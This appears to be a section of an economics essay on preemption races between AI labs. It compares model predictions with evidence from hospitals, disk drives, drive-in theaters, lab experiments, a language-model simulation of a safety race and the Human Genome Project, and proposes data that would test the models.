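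## Comparing the predictions with what people and firms have done

If labs preempt each other as the models predict, the first to invest should do so earlier than it would have without rivals, and keep little of the profit it could have made alone. Its timing should also change when a rival becomes stronger or drops out. These effects are hard to identify because nobody can see when a firm with rivals would have invested without them, and a leader may earn little because its product is poor. Economists therefore estimate firms' costs and profits from what the firms did, then calculate what the same firms would have done without the threat of preemption.

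### Hospitals and disk drives

A rival can change a firm's plans without any preemption. A hospital that buys a scanner takes patients from the hospital across town, so it may buy one when an owner of both hospitals would not. Economists call this business stealing. Preemption is the further effect of buying early to get ahead of the other hospital.

In the softer-prize example, an owner of both labs would invest only once, after 6.3 years, for a profit worth $46.5bn today. Two separate labs with fixed dates invest at 6.3 and 7.6 years and make $34.8bn between them. Their combined profit is lower because the second lab's investment earns it $4bn a year but takes $6bn a year from the first. If the labs can preempt each other, the first date moves to 5.4 years and their combined profit falls to $32.6bn. Competition therefore costs them $13.9bn, of which $11.7bn comes from business stealing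 and $2.2bn from preemption.

Schmidt-Dengler (2006), in *The Timing of New Technology Adoption: The Case of MRI*, finds the same pattern among American hospitals that bought magnetic resonance imaging scanners. He follows hospitals over time and uses differences in their purchase dates, local demand and number of competitors to estimate the costs and profits of buying. Competition substantially changed when hospitals bought scanners and their payoffs. Schmidt-Dengler attributes most of the change to business stealing and a significant but small share to preemption.

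This result should apply best to AI labs that share a market, as hospitals do when the second one in town to buy a scanner still has patients to scan. In a winner-take-all race, the whole loss comes from labs trying to enter first, so preemption would matter much more.

Hard disk makers faced a choice more like that of an AI lab with an older product to protect. *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2011) studies the industry from 1981 to 1998, when desktop computers moved from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives. It uses annual industry reports to estimate demand for each size and the cost of making it, then uses a model of the firms' decisions to find the sunk cost that best explains when each firm introduced the new drive. The preferred estimate of that cost is $2.0bn for established makers and $4.6bn for newcomers, yet the established makers moved more slowly.

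Igami measures the established firms' delay by comparing the share of them that had adopted the new drive by a given year with the share of newcomers that had. In the estimated model, the established firms' share is 10.3 percentage points lower on average. If firms had ignored their effect on rivals, the gap would have been 16.5 points. If established firms had not worried about losing sales of their old drives, it would have been 5.3 points. Preemption therefore narrowed the gap and the old product widened it, by similar amounts. The published version, *Estimating the Innovator’s Dilemma* (Igami, 2017), attributes at least 57% of the gap to the old product, up from 51% in the working paper.

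The estimate for preemption may be too high, because the calculation removes every way a firm might try to influence its rivals, not only preemption. Costs also fell much more slowly than in AI. The production cost of the new drives fell by 6.12% a year, and Igami assumes the sunk cost fell at the same rate. With Igami's discount rate of about 13%, a disk maker without rivals should have invested once the technology was worth 1.5 times its cost. At Epoch AI's central rate of cost decline and a 10% discount rate, a lab without rivals should wait until the technology is worth 15 times its cost, so preemption can destroy far more profit in AI.

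Old and new disk drives sold side by side for years, so an established maker lost some of its own sales by introducing the new drive. This gave it a reason to hold back that the firm in the earlier result did not have. That firm's $30bn business would disappear whoever built the new technology, so it was as willing to race as a newcomer. An AI lab whose older models keep selling after a rival's release has a reason to hold back similar to that of the established disk makers.

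A firm that waited could also miss the market. In the estimated model, an established maker's chance of adopting the new drive in a given year peaked at 37% in 1988 and then fell to 1%, because there were already too many producers. In the two-lab examples with a shared market, the follower can always enter profitably once the price is low enough, but a lab with many rivals may not be able to.

### Theaters, newspapers and failed pioneers

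Gil, Houde and colleagues (2021), in *Preemptive Entry and Technology Diffusion*, look for preemption in the spread of American drive-in theaters after the Second World War. Early entry should deter rivals most in medium-sized towns, where it is least certain whether a rival will enter. A very small town is unlikely to attract a second theater anyway, and competitors will enter a large town whatever the first owner does.

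The data, which cover 1945 to 1957, fit that prediction. The published version of *Preemptive Entry and Technology Diffusion* estimates that preemption increased early entry by up to 40% in mid-sized markets, compared with up to 50% in the working paper. Preemption raised entry costs by 5% but reduced a firm's expected value by only 1%. The working paper also finds no long-run effect on the number of theaters.

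A loss of 1% is far smaller than the complete loss of profit in the winner-take-all race. The theaters' costs probably fell much more slowly than the cost of AI, so they had less to gain from waiting, and many towns had room for more than one theater. The result shows that firms enter early to get ahead of rivals, but because of these differences it is a poor guide to how much AI labs would lose by doing so.

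Another test is what happens when a rival disappears. Hoppe describes a study by Genesove of American daily newspapers deciding whether to buy offset presses between 1964 and 1967. Where one of two newspapers had closed, the survivor was less likely to buy the new press. Preemption predicts this, but the survivor also had no rival left to take readers from. Hoppe's survey also covers a study of computer-controlled machine tools in Britain, which found that price expectations and firm size mattered but gave little evidence that the order of adoption did.

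Evidence on who profits from going first is just as mixed. Golder and Tellis studied 50 markets and found that almost half of the pioneers failed and that later entrants did better on average. Earlier studies had left out many failed pioneers, which made going first look safer. The high failure rate could mean that pioneers entered too early because they feared being overtaken, but pioneers can also fail because later firms have better products, as happened in some drug markets.

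For AI labs, profit on a single model is an even weaker test, because a lab that invests repeatedly may accept a loss on one model to gain experience, customers or data that will help it with the next. An analyst would need to follow the same lab through several generations of models to find out whether investing early was profitable.

### Paid subjects who can lose everything to a rival

Experimenters can set the costs and prizes that field researchers have to estimate. In *Preemption Games*, Anderson, Friedman and Oprea (2008) gave 72 subjects an investment whose value changed at random every fifth of a second, with an upward trend. A subject could invest at any moment and earn the current value minus a cost, or wait and risk losing the opportunity. The cost was a random number between 50 and 80, and each subject knew only their own.

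The subjects first played ten rounds alone, then 25 rounds in randomly chosen groups of three, where only the first to invest earned anything. The opportunity lasted an average of 29 seconds in some sessions and 67 seconds in others. The table gives the value at which, in theory, a subject should invest.

| Subject's cost | Alone, 29 seconds | Alone, 67 seconds | With two rivals, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
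| 50 | 75 | 90 | 60 |
| 65 | 97.5 | 117 | 70 |
| 80 | 120 | 144 | 80 |

The subjects' behavior matched most of the theory. In the published version, *Preemption Games* (Anderson, Friedman and Oprea, 2010), competition greatly lowered the value at which people invested, and the person with the lowest cost usually invested first. How long the opportunity was likely to last affected the decisions of people who played alone but made little difference when they had rivals. This fits the earlier result that a winner-take-all race removes the option to wait.

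The theory also predicts that people with higher costs will accept smaller profits, but the evidence for this was less clear. Some subjects may have added the same amount to their cost each time. They lost little by doing so, and earnings came close to the prediction.

In this experiment, the winner can expect a profit even with two rivals, because nobody knows the others' costs. A subject with a cost of 50 can wait for a value of nearly 60, since both rivals probably have higher costs. AI labs don't know each other's costs exactly either, so a lab with low costs might keep some profit in a real race. But the subjects saw at once when somebody else had invested, and labs may not if their rivals are secretive. The subjects also played many short rounds against changing opponents, so they got practice that labs don't get and had no reason to build trust.

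People are much slower to preempt each other in the centipede game, in which two players take turns to either take the larger of two growing piles of money or pass. If both players are selfish and know it, the first should take the larger pile immediately. In an experiment by McKelvey and Palfrey, which Hendricks cites, that happened in only 37 of 662 games. McKelvey and Palfrey could explain the results by supposing that players saw a small chance that their opponent was an altruist who would always pass.

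The altruist in the centipede game has the same role as the imitator in Hendricks's model, and a selfish player can imitate an altruist by waiting. The loser of the centipede game also gets the smaller pile, which grows as long as both players pass, so a little doubt about whether the other player is selfish can be enough to make a player wait a long time. But in the experiment by Anderson and colleagues, a player who is too late gets nothing.

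### Language models in an AI race

Researchers have started using language models as simulated participants in experiments, which would make it cheap to test many versions of a race. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models with people who had played the same game in an earlier study by Domingos and Han.

Two players, each representing an AI company, choose between safe and unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moves a company forward by 1 and an unsafe one by 1.5. The unsafe choice also earns 1.4 more in that round, whatever the other company does. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each round. The company ahead at the end wins 100, or the two share it if they are level.

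A winner may then lose everything, including what it earned along the way. The chance of this is the maximum risk (10%, 60% or 90%) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner chose unsafe development. If the maximum is 60%, a winner that made six unsafe choices in nine rounds has a 40% chance of losing everything. The company that finishes behind always keeps its earnings.

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
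|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, but the averages hide large differences in how the players behaved. The researchers sorted the sequences of choices into 11 common patterns and found all 11 among the people, while all of Claude Opus 5's games fell into two. It chose unsafe development almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%.

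People responded less sharply to risk than predicted. A model of how successful strategies spread predicts that 98% of choices will be unsafe at a maximum risk of 60% and only 2% at 90%, but Domingos and Han found no clear difference in people's choices between those two levels. People responded more to each other, and were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so or if they themselves were behind. They resemble Fudenberg and Koh's firms, which react to each other as they go, more than Armstrong's teams, which choose a level of safety once.

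The language models' choices also depended heavily on their instructions. In the models tested this way, changing the description of the company's executive from the most cautious to the most risk-loving raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. People's attitudes to risk, which Domingos and Han measured with a separate gamble, had almost no relation to how they played.

It is also unclear how well the language models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. The seven models in the comparison did not include this one and may have understood the game better. Pham and colleagues call their findings exploratory.

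They also ran races with three to five players, using two of the models, and unsafe play didn't rise steadily with the number of players. This is weak evidence against the prediction that more labs make a race more dangerous, because the payoffs changed along with the number of players.

The game tests how players trade safety for speed, but it leaves out falling costs and the choice of when to enter. It also doesn't test Tan's result about shared catastrophes, because only the winner can lose everything. The human results give some reason to think that labs will react to each other's risks. The results for language models are weak evidence of what labs will do, because changing the model or its instructions can make a cautious player reckless.

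### The race to sequence the human genome

The race between the public Human Genome Project and the company Celera is one of the closest historical parallels to a race between AI labs. Both sides wanted the same result, the cost of sequencing was falling quickly, and each knew the other might finish first.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 1990 | The public project starts, with a 15-year plan and a budget of about $3bn |
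| May 1998 | The biologist Craig Venter and the instrument maker Perkin-Elmer announce a company, later named Celera, to sequence the genome in three years |
| May 1998 | Days later, the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, doubles its funding for the public project |
| September 1998 | The public project moves its finishing date from 2005 to 2003 and plans a rough draft by the end of 2001 |
| March 1999 | The public project brings the draft forward to spring 2000 |
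| September 1999 | Celera starts to sequence human DNA |
| June 2000 | Both sides announce their drafts together at the White House |
| February 2001 | Both sides publish their drafts |
| April 2003 | The public project announces a finished sequence |

As the models predict, the public project moved its dates earlier soon after a strong rival, Celera, appeared. But Celera may not have been the only cause. Some of the project's scientists had wanted to go faster before Celera existed, and better machines would have allowed an earlier date anyway.

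In 1998 the public project paid about 50 cents for each finished letter of DNA, or $1.5bn for the genome's three billion letters. By late 2002 the cost was about 9 cents a letter, or $270m in total. That gives a g of about 0.42, which means the cost halved every 20 months. The National Human Genome Research Institute, which led the American part of the project, later estimated that producing a genome's worth of sequence cost about $95m in September 2001 and $10m in October 2006, which is nearly the same rate of decline.

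Celera started eight years after the public project and announced a draft on the same day. The wait calculation explains how this was possible. At a g of 0.42, a later starter can overtake any project that would take more than about 2.4 years on its original equipment, and the public project had planned to take 15. The public project kept up by buying the same new machines that Celera used. Celera also saved work by using the data that the public project released every day.

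Celera expected to spend a few hundred million dollars. At a discount rate of 10%, an investor with no rival should have waited until the prize was worth about five times the cost, or roughly $1.5bn for a $300m project. Celera's market value was more than $10bn in early 2000, so going ahead didn't look premature at the time. In hindsight, Celera invested much too early, because it never earned enough from its data to justify that value.

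Celera had planned to sell access to its database, but its rival was giving away much the same information. In March 2000, President Bill Clinton and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, called for free access to the raw data, and Celera's shares fell by about a fifth that day. The company stopped selling subscriptions in 2005 and released its data to the public. Investors' enthusiasm did help Celera raise more than $900m in a share sale shortly before the price collapsed. Perkin-Elmer's instrument business also did well by selling machines to both sides.

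The public project resembled the fearful lab. It made no profit from winning, but its leaders worried that a company would control access to the genome. Researchers benefited from getting the data sooner, although they benefited less for genes that Celera sequenced first. The economist Heidi Williams found that Celera's restrictions reduced research and product development based on those genes by 20–30%.

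The race also changed what the two sides produced. The public project had planned to release finished sequence but produced a rough draft first. Similarly, *The timing and location of entry in growing markets* (Bollinger, Doraszelski and colleagues, 2024) uses a model to show that, for shops and hotels, the threat of preemption affects where firms enter as well as when. AI labs in a close race might likewise release a less finished system, or one more like their rival's, without changing the release date much.

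Three differences limit the comparison between the genome race and the race between AI labs. The genome was a single prize, whereas AI labs compete again with each new model. The public genome project published its progress daily, so Celera always knew how far the project had got, while AI labs hide much of their progress. And a rushed first version of an AI model could do much more harm than a rushed first draft of the genome.

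The falling cost of sequencing is a closer match to AI, because in both cases the racers helped to cause it. The two sides bought hundreds of new machines and learned to run them on a large scale. Without the race, sequencing might have cost more than 9 cents a letter in 2002, and a project that waited would have saved less. Any estimate of what AI labs lose by racing has the same problem, since their own spending helps to bring costs down.

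### Data that would test the models on AI labs

AI labs are harder to study than hospitals or theaters because there are only a few leading labs and they compete in one world market, so researchers can't compare hundreds of towns with different numbers of rivals. They would instead need much more detailed records of each decision.

| Data | What researchers could learn from it |
|---|---|
| The date on which a lab made each large commitment it couldn't cancel | The entry date, which may be years before a public announcement |
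| The lab's forecast at the time of what the same project would cost later | Its solo date, and how much it gave up by not waiting |
| When the lab learned of a rival's progress, and any change of plan that followed | Whether fear of the rival moved the date |
| Income from each model before and after a rival matched it | How close the race is to winner-take-all |
| Research progress and chip prices when several labs slow down | How much of the cost decline the labs cause themselves |

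Public spending figures can't show whether a lab invested early to preempt a rival, because it was optimistic, or because finance was cheap. Its internal forecasts could. If a lab expected the price of an investment to halve within a year, had no urgent need for the income from it and still invested at once, fear of a rival would be a likely reason.

Researchers could use Anthropic's delay in training its next model as a natural test, comparing the dates rival labs had planned before Anthropic announced it with the dates they kept to afterwards. If rivals slowed down too, fear of Anthropic was probably one of their reasons to hurry. If they didn't, they could still be preempting each other.

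A better test would use a technology that only two labs are close to building, such as a specialized system for science or robotics. The evidence from drive-in theaters suggests looking at technologies of moderate value, where a second lab might or might not enter. If labs commit earliest to these and wait longer for technologies that nobody else wants to build, general optimism about AI could not easily explain the pattern.

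Labs are unlikely to publish such records while they are racing, since a rival could use them. Outside evaluators working inside the labs could collect the dates and forecasts and release them after a year or two, when they would be of little use to rivals.
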